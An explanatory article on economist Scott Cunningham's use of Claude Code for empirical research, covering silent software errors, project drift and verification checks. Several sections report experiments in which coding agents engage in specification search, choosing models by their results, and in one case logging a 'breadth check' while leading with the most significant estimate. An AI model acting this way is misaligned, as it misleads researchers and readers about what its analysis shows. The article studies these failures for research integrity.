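# Scott Cunningham on errors, verification and responsibility in AI-assisted empirical research

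## Mistakes that go unnoticed when an agent does the analysis

Scott Cunningham is an economist at Baylor University and the author of *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, a textbook on estimating the effects of policies from data. Since December 2025 he has written a newsletter series about doing empirical research with Claude Code, which reached number 56 in July 2026. Claude Code is Anthropic's AI coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and revises code in a user's files with little step-by-step direction. A researcher can give it a dataset and a question and get back scripts, tables, figures and even a draft manuscript. Cunningham is enthusiastic about it and has no plan to stop using it, but he complains that agents have made research easy to produce without making it equally easy to verify. Verifying an analysis, in his sense, means establishing that it is correct and that it is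 the analysis the researcher meant to run.

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many researchers this concerns. Of the 1,260 quantitative social scientists who answered its survey in February and March 2026, 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. Among economists, 39% used one that often. Anthropic recruited respondents for a study that offered access to paid Claude accounts, so the sample probably leans toward people who were already curious about AI, and the true share of regular agent users was probably lower. Of those who used agents, 97% had AI write code for analyzing quantitative data, the kind of work in which the errors Cunningham describes occur.

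### The method behind most of the cases

Nearly all of Cunningham's examples involve difference-in-differences, a method researchers use when a policy reached some places but not others and was not randomly assigned. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025), which Cunningham co-wrote, calls it arguably the most popular quasi-experimental research design.

Suppose one group of counties adopts a policy and a second group does not. The average outcome rises from 10 to 14 in the adopting counties and from 8 to 9 in the others. Since the other counties rose by 1 without the policy, the estimated effect is (14 − 10) − (9 − 8) = 3. Cunningham describes this calculation as four averages and three subtractions. Interpreting the result as causal requires the parallel trends assumption, which here means that the adopting counties would also have risen by 1, to 11, without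 the policy.

The 3 is an estimate of the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), the mean effect of a policy on the units that received it. An ATT is one kind of estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including its population, period and weights. Suppose the policy raises the outcome by 2 in a county of 900,000 people and by 6 in a county of 100,000. The average effect is 4 if the counties are weighted equally and 2.4 if they are weighted by population. Both numbers are correct ATTs, and a script that computes one when the researcher wanted the other will run without an error message.

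Things get harder when places adopt a policy in different years. The older approach is a regression with two-way fixed effects:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \delta D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ absorbs permanent differences between units, $\lambda_t$ absorbs whatever affected every unit in period $t$, and $\delta$ is the reported effect of the treatment $D$. The treatment can be a yes or no, or a continuous amount such as a wage in dollars. The estimate can be wrong because the regression can use places that already have the policy as comparisons for places just getting it. If the policy is still raising an early adopter's outcome by 2 a year, that comparison subtracts the 2 from the late adopter's estimated effect.

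Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna designed their estimator to avoid this. It sorts units into cohorts by adoption date. For each cohort and each period, it runs a small comparison like the one with the counties, and the comparison group includes only units that have not yet adopted or never will. It then averages the results. If parallel trends looks believable only among similar places, a user can add covariates, which are background characteristics such as income or population. Cunningham uses this estimator more than any other in the series and has taught the paper behind it since 2021.

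### Knowing where a number came from

When Cunningham wrote his own code he made mistakes, but he always knew which script had produced which number because he had written the scripts himself. An agent gives him a finished table. He can read the code afterwards, but that is now a separate task, and nothing in the process requires it.

Cunningham grants that some professors who run large labs have relied for years on code written by research assistants, and have learned to manage people rather than scripts. He never had assistants. Writing the code himself also served as his check on it, and he now has to replace that check. This is urgent because of silent errors, which trigger no warning and leave output that looks normal. A crash stops the work until somebody deals with it, but a silent error can stay in a draft until a referee finds it, and may never be found.

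### Faults in the software underneath

In June 2026, on a computer he did not normally use, Cunningham ran the Callaway and Sant'Anna estimator through `did`, a package for the statistics language R. Some of the estimator's small comparisons came back as missing values. He knew that made no sense, because each comparison needs outcomes in the relevant cells and covariates from the starting period, and his data had both.

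Cunningham spent about four hours on the problem with Claude Code. The possible causes included a badly built panel, an error in the counter that numbered the weeks, empty cells, and missing covariates for the places that never adopted. He had two Claude sessions open and passing findings to each other. Each pursued its own conjectures and settled on conclusions that were all wrong. The next morning he remembered that Callaway kept a newer version of the package on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The machine had the version from CRAN, the standard archive for R packages. He installed the GitHub version and the problem went away.

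The missing values were visible on the screen, so this was not strictly a silent error. An agent's mistake didn't cause it either, and a person working alone on a new laptop could have lost the same afternoon. The run of confident explanations is more worrying. A researcher less sure of the method might well have accepted that covariates were missing for the never-adopters, dropped those units, and got a clean table with no visible sign of the fault.

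Some software fails invisibly, and Cunningham's best evidence of this comes from a project in which Claude found the failures. Cunningham (2026), in *Six Packages, One Estimator*, had Claude Code write 96 scripts that ran the Callaway and Sant'Anna estimator in six packages across R, Stata and Python. The data covered 5,172 Brazilian municipalities, which opened community mental health centers at different dates between 2002 and 2016, and the outcome was the homicide rate. Each package got the same 16 specifications, which differed only in their covariates.

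The six packages agreed almost perfectly without covariates, with effects between 0.3105 and 0.3122, but their estimates diverged with covariates. In nine of the sixteen specifications, `did` returned an effect of exactly zero for every cohort and year, with no warning or error message.

The cause was one covariate, a population trend with values around ten billion, while others were far smaller, such as a rural share of about 0.4. To adjust for covariates, the software has to invert a matrix built from them, and a computer keeps only 15 or 16 significant digits. The standard measure of how error-prone this inversion is is the condition number, the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. Above roughly 4.5 × 10¹⁵, the computer can no longer invert the matrix reliably, and here the condition number was around 10¹⁹. The matrix failed the package's check, so the package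 filled all 210 cohort-by-year cells with zeros instead of estimates. When Cunningham rescaled every covariate to mean zero and standard deviation one, the package replaced the zeros with estimates between about 0.5 and 0.7.

The only clue was that the standard errors next to the zeros were missing. Someone reading the raw output line by line would probably have noticed. But an agent that plots the point estimates may never show anyone that the standard errors are missing, and a flat line at zero looks like a finding that the policy did nothing.

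The zeros explained only part of the disagreement. With the population trend as the only covariate, one R package (`ddml`) gave 0.45 and one Stata package (`csdid`) gave 1.15, and rescaling did not close gaps of that kind. These packages model each municipality's probability *p* of adopting and weight the comparison units by *p*/(1 − *p*), which rises from 1 when *p* is 0.5 to 999 when *p* is 0.999. Some cohorts had as few as 47 adopting municipalities against about 4,000 comparisons, so a few unusual municipalities could get enormous weights, and each package handles that differently.

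In *Claude Code 31*, Cunningham (2026) told his subscribers that the same estimator gave different numbers, which slightly overstates the result. He explains in his slides that the R and Stata defaults are two versions of the estimator that fit the adoption probabilities differently, and `ddml` fits them with machine learning. So some of the spread comes from statistical choices hidden in default settings. That is a problem, but a different one from broken code, and it does not explain the zeros.

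Claude wrote all 96 scripts, so its own mistakes could have affected the results. The near-perfect agreement without covariates offers decent reassurance, because that baseline would probably have shown a discrepancy if Claude had mixed up the sample or the comparison group in one language. It would not expose a mistake in how a script handled covariates. Cunningham also notes in the agents' favor that an audit like this would have taken a human team months, so nobody had done it.

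### Correct code, wrong analysis

Cunningham thinks the agents' worst mistakes are in their reasoning, not their code, and that they differ from the mistakes people make. In the county example, an agent could compare the two groups only after the policy and report an effect of 14 − 9 = 5. But 2 of those 5 points were there before the policy, because the adopting counties started at 10 and the others at 8. The number is plausible and the code is valid, so no software test would flag the mistake. To catch it, someone has to know that the answer should be the difference between the two groups' changes. His main evidence for reasoning problems in practice is an experiment on the minimum wage, in which agents given a hint about the expected result changed their methods.

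### Drift over a long project

The failures covered so far happen in a single sitting. Cunningham took months to notice a slower kind, which he calls drift.

Cunningham at first believed Claude Code was lowering his error rate. After an early disaster with his own code, he had spent years building habits to prevent mistakes: consistent file names, separate folders for raw and cleaned data, and scripts that produce every table automatically. The agent did all of this easily, and more neatly than he did. But on his longer projects he began to find problems. One result had no script behind it because Claude had produced it during a conversation and never saved the code. The set of observations in the analysis had changed, and the units counted as treated were slightly different from those counted months earlier. Cunningham says he began to feel he needed a structured workflow during a long project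 in which the size of the analytical sample changed.

In the county example, a revised cleaning script might drop a few slow-growing places from the comparison group, so that the group's average rises by 2 instead of 1. The estimated effect then falls from 3 to 2. Each script still runs and the new table looks just like the old one, so only someone who remembers the old estimate or wrote down the old sample size has a reason to question the result.

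Cunningham has attention deficit disorder, and he used to compensate by handling the same files so often that he knew them by heart. Now he concentrates on the conversation with the agent, and after even two days away he can no longer remember which of the many scripts and figures are current. The folders don't help, because they look tidy. In graduate school he made messes of his own, such as ten dated copies of one file, but he could see that those were disorganized.

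Cunningham partly blames himself for the drift, because he works through long, loose dialogue instead of planning tasks in advance. A researcher who fixed the sample on the first day and had a script check it on every run might see far less drift. He does not report how far any estimate moved, and in June he was still rebuilding the affected project from scratch. The effect of drift on results is therefore almost unmeasured, although the experience of it is well described.

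### Invented references and invented data

Cunningham writes less about fabrication, the failure most people expect from a language model, than about the other failures. Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, an anonymous set of reading notes on his newsletter, describes two of his responses to it. For references, he built a tool that assigns each citation to a separate agent, which compares it with online sources. For code, he treats hallucination as a form of measurement error, a random mistake that an agent is unlikely to repeat identically if it rewrites the analysis in another programming language.

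The analogy to measurement error suits a mistyped variable name much better than an invention such as a nonexistent article, because measurement error scatters around a true value and the article has none. Invented data are an even worse problem. If an agent made up a dataset and saved it, scripts in R, Stata and Python would all reproduce the made-up result to the last decimal.

This matters for papers that agents write from start to finish. In March 2026 Cunningham examined 651 of them from the APE project at the Social Catalyst Lab. The opening of his essay, which Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* reproduces, describes them as written with no human guidance and as estimating causal effects "with real data". He had made one himself earlier that month. According to a published summary of his *Claude Code 29* (2026), Claude used data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Centers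 for Disease Control to produce a complete paper on marijuana legalization and labor markets in about three and a half hours while he watched Netflix.

He may well be right that the data are real, since agencies like these publish their files and a script to download one is easy to write. But he studied the 651 papers by sending them to OpenAI for analysis. A finished manuscript only describes its data, so a model reading it cannot determine whether the numbers came from the agency. To check, someone has to download the source file again and compare it with the one the scripts used. That is not hard for one paper, but it is a lot of work for 651, and this kind of work has not become easy.

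### How often does this happen?

Cunningham's cases show that these failures occur, but not how often, because he does not count the analyses that went fine. Some cases include enough detail for anyone to check, like the matrix that `did` could not invert. Errors look common in his posts because people tend to write newsletters about work that went wrong, but they also look rarer than they are because he can only write about the ones he caught.

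Cunningham's expertise makes the second bias hard to estimate. He caught the missing values because he knows this one estimator very well, and he says he would have no idea what a wrong answer looks like with the models economists use to estimate consumer demand. Most users are less able than he is to spot such errors. Doctoral students and postdocs have had less time than tenured professors to learn what a wrong table looks like, yet in the survey by Anthropic just over a quarter of them used coding agents at least weekly, more than twice the rate among tenured professors.

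It would be a mistake to treat the package audit's count of nine specifications out of sixteen as a rate, because all nine included the one badly scaled covariate. Cunningham set one of the six packages aside as unusable. The other five differed by less than 0.08 in the three specifications that had covariates but left out the badly scaled one.

Human researchers also make mistakes that go unnoticed, so a fair assessment of agents has to compare the two. Years ago, on his first empirical project, which involved no agent, Cunningham left stale code in a data-cleaning file. He found it only after a journal had asked him to revise the paper, and when he fixed it the significant result disappeared. He never sent the paper back. He suspects that for every such error somebody catches, many more reach print. A fair test would give agents and human researchers the same data and the same question,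 with graders who already know the right answer. It would count the wrong answers from each group and how many of them their authors noticed.

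## How agents search for specifications: the minimum-wage experiment

*Claude Code 45* (Cunningham 2026) reports an experiment that is a partial version of such a test. Cunningham gave 300 Claude agents the same data and told them all to estimate how raising the minimum wage affects employment. Nobody could grade the answers, because economists disagree about the right one. But he could give some of the agents a hint about the result to expect and see whether it changed their methods.

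He chose the minimum wage because decades of research have not settled its effect on employment, so a hint in either direction is believable. In a competitive labor market, a higher minimum should reduce employment, but where employers have enough power to hold wages down, it can leave employment unchanged or even raise it. In a 2015 University of Chicago survey, 26% of experts agreed that gradually raising the federal minimum would reduce the employment rate, 24% disagreed and 38% were uncertain.

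The full paper is called "Many Agents and the Minimum Wage". In April 2026 Cunningham described it as a revise and resubmit, meaning a journal's editors had asked for changes before deciding whether to publish it. In his newsletter he doesn't separate the comparisons he planned from those he noticed afterwards.

### The design

Every agent received a panel of US states with each state's minimum wage and employment figures from a household survey and employer records. Each also received a summary of the guide to difference-in-differences by Baker and colleagues, including its warnings about two-way fixed effects. Cunningham then randomly split the agents into three equal groups. The first got nothing more. The second got a negative prime, a short summary of the literature listing four papers that found job losses. The third got a null prime of the same length, listing four papers that found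 no effect.

He ran this twice, each time with 150 agents in three groups of 50. In wave 1 the agents could use only the Callaway and Sant'Anna estimator. In wave 2 they could choose among that, a related estimator by Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, and two-way fixed effects. Of the three, only two-way fixed effects accepts the minimum wage as a dollar amount. The other two need a yes-or-no variable for whether a state raised its minimum wage.

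All 150 agents in wave 1 obeyed the instruction. Nearly all of them (97%) studied teen employment and none added covariates, so their main remaining choice was which years to cover. They chose different years and got different estimates, but the spread looked about the same with either prime or with none.

Cunningham compared the groups with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of one group's estimates are below zero and 50% of another's are, the gap at zero is 10 percentage points. The p-values were very large, which makes a big effect of the primes unlikely. But with 50 agents in each group, a gap must be about 27 points to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could have missed a modest effect. One hint of such an effect is that the agents with the negative prime had a lower average estimate, mainly because more of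 them studied the years after 2009, when states raised their minimum wages by larger amounts.

In wave 2, the agents with the negative prime chose two-way fixed effects about 24 percentage points more often than the others. Their estimates also became more negative, while the estimates in the other groups hardly moved. The difference in estimator choice is probably real, since the margin of error for groups of 50 and 100 is at most about 17 points, but it could be anywhere from 7 to 41 points.

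### Why the estimates moved

Cunningham's explanation is longer panels and a different measure of the treatment, each of which changes the estimand. He mostly ruled out the more obvious explanation, the bias that two-way fixed effects can have when already treated states serve as comparisons. When he ran two-way fixed effects and the Callaway and Sant'Anna estimator on the same years, the estimates were almost the same, largely because the data included many never-treated states.

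Suppose minimum wage increases reduced teen employment by an average of 1 point in the 2000s and 3 points in the 2010s, with the same number of increases in each decade. A study of the 2010s gives −3 and a study of both decades gives −2. Both numbers are correct, but they are averages over different increases.

In wave 2, the agents that had the negative prime and used two-way fixed effects had panels covering 21.6 years on average, compared with 17.1 years for the agents with the negative prime in wave 1. Cunningham attributes the difference to federal minimum-wage increases. A federal increase applies to every state, so it leaves the Callaway and Sant'Anna estimator with no untreated states. Panels for that estimator therefore have to fit between federal increases, while panels for two-way fixed effects can span them.

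This can't be the full explanation. The last federal increase took effect in 2009 and his minimum wage data end in 2022, so a panel that starts after that increase has at most 13 full years. The earlier gaps between increases in his data were shorter. Wave 1 panels averaged 17.1 years, so some of them, and probably many, already spanned a federal increase. An agent could use such a panel by counting a state as treated only when its minimum wage rose above the federal one, which leaves the states at the federal minimum as comparisons.

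The treatment measure matters even more. Suppose one state raises its minimum by $1 and loses 1 point of teen employment, while another raises it by $3 and loses 3 points. A yes-or-no measure gives an average effect of −2 points per increase, while a dollar measure gives −1 point per dollar. In real data, the dollar regression weights each state according to whether its minimum is above or below the sample average, and some of the weights are negative. The result is generally not an ATT, and Cunningham concedes that this applies to his own graph, which uses that label.

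That weakens the main result of wave 2 more than he acknowledges. His comparison mixes estimates of the effect per increase, per dollar, or per unit of whatever measure each agent used, so differences in units alone could account for some of the shift toward negative numbers. An agent that used the logarithm of the minimum wage, as many published studies do, would report the effect of multiplying the wage by about 2.7, which would be large even if an ordinary increase had very little effect.

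Statistical significance doesn't depend on units in this way, and it changed a lot between waves. After Cunningham dropped one outlier, only 3 of 49 wave 1 estimates from agents with the negative prime were significant, while almost half of the estimates from the wave 2 agents he compares them with were. But longer panels and a finer measure also make the same true effect easier to detect, because they give a regression more information.

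### How many agents switched?

Cunningham writes that over two-thirds of the group with the negative prime used continuous measures of the minimum wage, and that none in the other groups did. It isn't clear what the two-thirds is a share of.

If he means all 50 agents, at least 34 used a continuous measure. He also mentions four that used two-way fixed effects with a yes-or-no measure, so at least 38 of the 50 (76%) used two-way fixed effects. Given the 24-point gap, roughly half of the 100 agents in the other groups did too. It would be remarkable if none of those had tried a measure in dollars.

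Cunningham seems more likely to mean two-thirds of the agents that used two-way fixed effects. The four with a yes-or-no measure would then be a little under a third of that group, which would have only about 13 to 15 agents. Very few of the other 100 agents would have used two-way fixed effects at all, so it would mean little that none of them used a dollar measure. About ten agents would account for the whole change of measure.

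The comparison of panel lengths has a different weakness, because Cunningham randomized the primes but the agents chose their own estimators. Using a long panel is a reason to pick two-way fixed effects, so the agents that picked it could have longer panels even if the prime had no effect on panel length. Randomization protects only comparisons that include every agent in each randomized group, regardless of estimator. Cunningham makes that comparison for the estimates, but for panel length he gives only the comparison with wave 1.

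It's also unclear whether the agents were looking for a negative result or copying the papers in the prime. Cunningham rejects copying as an explanation for the choice of two-way fixed effects, because studies that found no effect used such regressions too, but he doesn't consider whether copying explains the dollar measure. If the papers in the negative prime used dollars or logarithms more often than the papers in the null prime, the agents may have picked up the method from those papers as well as the finding.

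### From "isn't p-hacking" to specification search

In April 2026 Cunningham wrote of these results, "This isn't p-hacking." P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. He was describing something milder, where a researcher makes a few passing remarks about the literature and the agent ends up with a different estimand without anyone intending it. But the April results came from finished analyses, which don't show how many others the agent tried first.

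Two weeks later he had read Claude Code's session logs, which a graduate student had told him about during a talk he gave at MIT. The logs record the agent's actions and stated reasons, including work it abandoned. In them he found agents that ran a model, looked at the estimate, and wrote that they would try a different model because the effect was not what they expected. He now described this as specification search, in which an agent tries several models and reports one because of the result it gives, and said the agents did it in response to the primes.

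This was a substantial change of view, and it was reasonable if the logs he described are typical. But he didn't report how often agents wrote this, and without that figure for the agents with no prime, it is hard to tell whether the hints caused the searching or only gave it a direction.

The economist Jason Fletcher replied in *AI Reasoning vs. AI Justification* that an agent's log may contain justifications rather than reasoning. He had heard computer science students discuss evidence that a model sometimes acts first and explains the action afterwards. Economists generally trust what people do over what they say, and Fletcher thinks they should be as wary of an agent's log. He also attributes much of the trouble to "user error", because an agent has to fill in whatever the researcher left unsaid.

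Fletcher is right that the logs are poor evidence of motive, but most of Cunningham's point still holds, because a log records which models the agent ran and in what order. If an agent saw a small positive estimate, ran another model and reported that one instead, it switched after seeing the result, whatever reason it wrote down. The charge of user error is partly fair, because in wave 2 Cunningham had told the agents they could use two-way fixed effects, though they had also read the warnings about it.

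Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, give an example of why an agent's stated reasons need checking. They gave GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, survey data on immigration and support for welfare, and asked it to lead with the most compelling finding for a policy brief. The agent ran the same regression on six outcomes. It wrote in its log that it was running the later regressions as a "breadth check" and was not letting the results decide when to stop or whether to change the model. It then led with the outcome that had the clearest negative estimate.

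To see whether the result had driven the choice of analysis, they reran the agent on 1,000 random subsets of the countries. It chose the same analysis in 79 of the 500 subsets where that analysis gave a p-value at least as small as the original, and in 32 of the 500 where it didn't. This method relies on what the agent does when the data change, so it largely avoids Fletcher's objection.

### Can a hint steer an agent?

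Other studies disagree about how much a hint can shift agents' estimates. Asher and colleagues ran 640 sessions with Claude and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in 2026. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) summarizes that study and another as finding that explicit prompting could get agents to inflate their estimates, but directional framing alone produced only modest shifts.

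Miao and colleagues found a larger effect in their own experiment. They told Claude Code agents to hold a belief, for example that immigration erodes support for the welfare state, and gave agents with opposite beliefs the same data. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and then reported one of the 100. In the first round both sides got nearly identical results. The results diverged as the two sides tried different models in later rounds, and each side tended to report a model that suited its belief. One agent treated a negative estimate as a finding, while an agent with the opposite belief attributed a nearly identical estimate to differences between countries and added controls.

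The models the agents ran are the clearest evidence that a belief alone can direct a search. But the instructions required a search, and a belief has many more chances to affect the result when an agent must fit 100 models and pick one than when Cunningham only told an agent to use its discretion.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, got a different answer on the same immigration question. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each. When they gave the agents an anti-immigration researcher's prior, the agents changed their methods, but their estimates and verdicts stayed about the same. An explicit instruction to look for supporting results raised the share of Claude Code runs that called the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, although the coefficients barely changed. Claude Code had mostly left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict,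 such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant.

Cunningham saw a milder version of this. He asked his agents to interpret their results and had another model, GPT-4o mini, score each answer from −1 (confident that the effect is negative) to +1 (confident that it is positive). The agents with the negative prime wrote more confidently that the minimum wage reduces employment, even in wave 1, where their estimates were not detectably different. This is less suspicious than a change of method, because an agent that has just read about four papers finding job losses may be weighing them along with its own estimate. The wording would still mislead someone who reads only the conclusion.

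The age of the models may explain some of the disagreement. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated Miao and colleagues' immigration experiment with the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and got much the same result. Of the 18 anti-immigration agents, 13 reported significant negative effects, and 9 of the 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant positive ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent on either side reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief. Cunningham had finished his experiment by the end of April 2026, so his agents probably ran on older models than these two, and the effect of his negative prime may not hold for current models.

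### Sound analyses, selected for significance

The newer models still search, though. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a job program that had no effect on anything and asked agents for one compelling, defensible finding. A single test planned in advance would be significant about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the datasets and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

They also ran a minimum-wage study using David Card and Alan Krueger's well-known 1994 survey of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. New Jersey had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05, and Pennsylvania had not. When asked for the most statistically compelling result it could justify, GPT-6-Luna reported that the increase added 2.97 workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025.

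Gunsilius and colleagues then reran the agent on about 3,000 random subsets of 150 restaurants. It chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the subsets where that analysis gave a p-value of 0.025 or less, and in 7.2% of the others. If the increase had no true effect, a p-value that small would turn up 2.5% of the time, so the agent would choose this analysis in about 0.025 × 12.6% + 0.975 × 7.2% ≈ 7.3% of all cases. Their correction multiplies the p-value by the ratio of the two rates:

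$$p_{\text{corrected}} = p \times \frac{\Pr(\text{chosen} \mid \text{p-value of } p \text{ or less})}{\Pr(\text{chosen})} \approx 0.025 \times \frac{12.6}{7.3} \approx 0.043$$

The finding weakens but doesn't disappear, although the upper confidence bound on the corrected value is 0.052. AI reviewers judged 98.5% of the agent's analyses methodologically sound, and 99.5% after a second model audited the verdicts. A referee reading one of these analyses would therefore probably find nothing wrong. The referee would need to know which other analyses the agent would have reported if the numbers had come out differently.

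Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved better on the same task. Its ratio was almost exactly 1, and in one run it declined to lead with the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data. But on the simulated program with no effects, it reported a significant finding 74% of the time. These requests put more pressure on the agents than Cunningham's did, because he never asked for a compelling result.

### How much human researchers vary

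Human researchers also disagree when given the same task. Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, had 146 research teams carry out the same causal analysis three times. With few constraints, the middle half of the estimates covered a range of 3.1 percentage points. When all the teams had to use the same research design, the range grew to 4.0, largely because they didn't follow the design closely. It fell to 2.4 when they also received data that had already been cleaned. The agents in wave 1 followed instructions more closely than these teams did, since all 150 used the estimator Cunningham prescribed.

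Agents' choices also vary when they are given no hint. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock market data and the same six hypotheses, and the agents differed substantially in how they measured the outcomes. So a spread of estimates like the one in wave 1 is not by itself a sign of bias.

People's beliefs affect their results too. Miao and colleagues put the average gap between the two sides' estimates at 0.028 among 42 human teams that had stated a view on immigration, compared with 0.020 among their agents. On that evidence, the agents were somewhat less biased than people. But they were also much faster. An agent took about 15 minutes and $1.68 to fit its 100 models and choose one, so a researcher who dislikes the answer can easily ask for another.

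## The checks Cunningham recommends and what they can catch

After the minimum-wage experiment, Cunningham advised researchers to pre-register, or write down the analysis before running it. He cares more about settling the estimand (the quantity to be estimated) in advance than about filing a formal document, because otherwise an agent can change what it is estimating partway through the analysis.

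### Before estimation

Cunningham wants researchers to define the estimand in potential outcomes and not just call it "the ATT". Each unit $i$ has an outcome with the policy, $Y_i(1)$, and an outcome without it, $Y_i(0)$, and nobody can observe both at once. An average effect on the adopters is then

$$\theta = \sum_{i \in \text{adopters}} w_i \,[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)]$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. In the earlier example, the choice of weights decided whether two counties had an average effect of 4 or 2.4. Once the weights are on paper, anyone can see which of the two a script should produce. In the minimum-wage experiment, a definition that specified a yes-or-no increase would have made the switch to dollars an obvious departure.

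A plan like this does more to protect researchers from their agents than to assure readers that the model was chosen before anyone saw the results. When the data are public, a researcher can have an agent run a hundred models and register the best one the same day.

Naming the estimand is also the first item on "Pedro's Checklist", a nine-step list that Cunningham took from a presentation by Pedro Sant'Anna and teaches in his workshops. The second is a table of how many units adopted at each date and how many never did. The counts matter because software that estimates each unit's probability of adopting needs roughly 7 to 10 adopters per covariate. Four treated counties can't support five covariates, and some packages then drop the covariates without warning. In Cunningham's audit of six packages, the smallest cohorts had 47 municipalities, enough for four to six covariates, but seven of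 his sixteen specifications had eight or more.

The researcher then plots which units adopted when, and chooses covariates by their normalized difference:

$$\frac{\bar{X}_1 - \bar{X}_0}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_0^2)/2}}$$

The numerator is the gap between the adopters' mean and the other units' mean, and the denominator is a typical standard deviation. If income averages $54,000 in adopting counties and $50,000 in the others, and both standard deviations are $10,000, the result is 0.4. Cunningham includes any covariate above 0.25 in absolute value, so he would include income. If adopters averaged $52,000, the result would be 0.2 and he would leave income out.

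This threshold is a bit crude. A covariate threatens parallel trends when the groups differ on it and it also affects how the outcome would have changed without the policy. The normalized difference measures only the gap between the groups, so a covariate at 0.2 with a strong influence on the trend can bias the estimate more than one at 0.4 with none. It also doesn't show whether the software can handle the variable. The population trend that made `did` return zeros had a normalized difference of 0.70, so a researcher following the rule would have included it.

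Finally, the researcher plots the average outcome over time for each cohort and for the units that never adopted the policy. These plots often show missing data and groups whose outcomes were already diverging before the policy. Cunningham runs the estimator only after these checks.

The checklist depends on a person stopping at each step. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a related idea by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce complete studies from four health and population datasets. In one version the model did everything. The other version added safeguards. Fixed code prepared the data and computed the estimates, and a person had to approve the question, the research design and the decision to publish. Expert reviewers found critical failures in 72 of 100 runs without the safeguards and 16 of 100 with them.

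The human approvals may have contributed only modestly to the improvement. In a smaller test that kept the fixed code but removed the approvals, failures rose from 4 in 20 runs to 7 in 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues also count a study as a success if the person rejects it for a flaw. The 16% therefore measures how often a bad study got through, and 35 of the 100 runs with safeguards still lacked a credible research design.

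### While the project is running

In *Claude Code Part 12*, Cunningham has Claude Code keep progress notes in the project folder because it starts each session with no memory of the last one. He also asks it to guess what he is about to ask, which can reveal a misunderstanding before it writes code based on it. And he constantly asks for figures, because he finds errors easier to see in a picture than in a table.

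Whether a figure helps catch an error depends on what it shows. A plot of the raw homicide rates beside the flat line of zeros from `did` would at least have given a reader something to compare the zeros with.

In June 2026 Cunningham was also building a dashboard in which each table or figure is a card that flips over to show the code behind it. He calls this "psychological verification", because it gives him back some of his old sense of where a number came from. It would expose a result that has no script, but it can't check whether the script is right.

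Cunningham bases these checks on the rule that zero error is a constraint, in the economist's sense. A researcher may choose any tools, speed and degree of automation that satisfy the constraint, but may not accept a few mistakes in exchange for faster work. He considers "almost right" results unacceptable because a small discrepancy means there is a mistake somewhere.

Nobody can confirm that a project has zero errors, because silent errors give no visible sign. In practice, a researcher follows the rule by explaining every discrepancy, however small. That is a good habit, although some discrepancies turn out not to be mistakes.

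### Referee 2

When a project is finished, Cunningham opens a new Claude Code session, which has no memory of the conversation that produced the work, and instructs it to act as a hostile referee. MixtapeTools, his public collection of research tools, adds an earlier step called Blindspot, which tests whether the researcher has understood the output.

An adaptation of the protocol, Claude Code Skills for Academic Research's *Referee 2*, divides the work into five audits:

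- **Code:** the agent looks for bugs and gaps in logic, and reports the file and line number of each.
- **Replication:** it rewrites the analysis in at least one other language and compares the results.
- **Files:** it scores from 1 to 10 how ready the project is for public release.
- **Output:** it checks that scripts generate every table, figure and statistic in the text. A table that someone typed by hand counts as a major fault.
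- **Econometrics:** it assesses whether the specifications make sense and whether the paper interprets them correctly.

The agent then writes a report with a verdict, the author responds, and a second round checks the response.

Referee 2 may run the author's code but must never change it. LeadDev's *Your AI coding agents might need an org chart* describes a test that gives some support for this ban. On 116 Python tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 alone passed 91.4%. When Codex, running GPT-5.5, reviewed Claude's answers and could rewrite them, the pass rate fell to 82.8%. When Claude reviewed Codex's answers instead, the pass rate rose from 71.6% to 89.7%, so the harm depends on which model does the reviewing. These tasks were programming puzzles with known answers, whereas a research project would have no pass rate to show that the reviewer had made things worse.

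### When three languages agree

The replication audit relies on a probability argument. In *Claude Code 24*, Cunningham treats coding errors as random and specific to a language. His example is the Stata command `replace x = 10 if x > 10`, which is meant to cap a variable at 10. Stata treats missing values as larger than any number, so the command also turns every missing value into a 10. The equivalent line in R or Python would not, so the results would differ.

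Suppose each version has a 5% chance of containing an error, independently of the others. All three are then wrong with probability

$$0.05^3 = 0.000125$$

or 1 in 8,000. They would also have to be wrong in the same way to produce matching numbers, so a false match is even less likely.

Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that the agent misreads the question and carries the misreading into every version. The chance that a single script is wrong is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.9%. If the researcher compares three languages and fixes every discrepancy, the chance of error falls to just over 2%. Almost all of the remaining risk is the shared misreading, which adding a fourth language would not catch.

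In *Claude Code 33*, Cunningham gives a real case of the mistake from the county example, in which Claude compared two groups without subtracting the difference that existed before the policy. If versions in R, Stata and Python all contained the same mistake, they would agree exactly on the wrong number.

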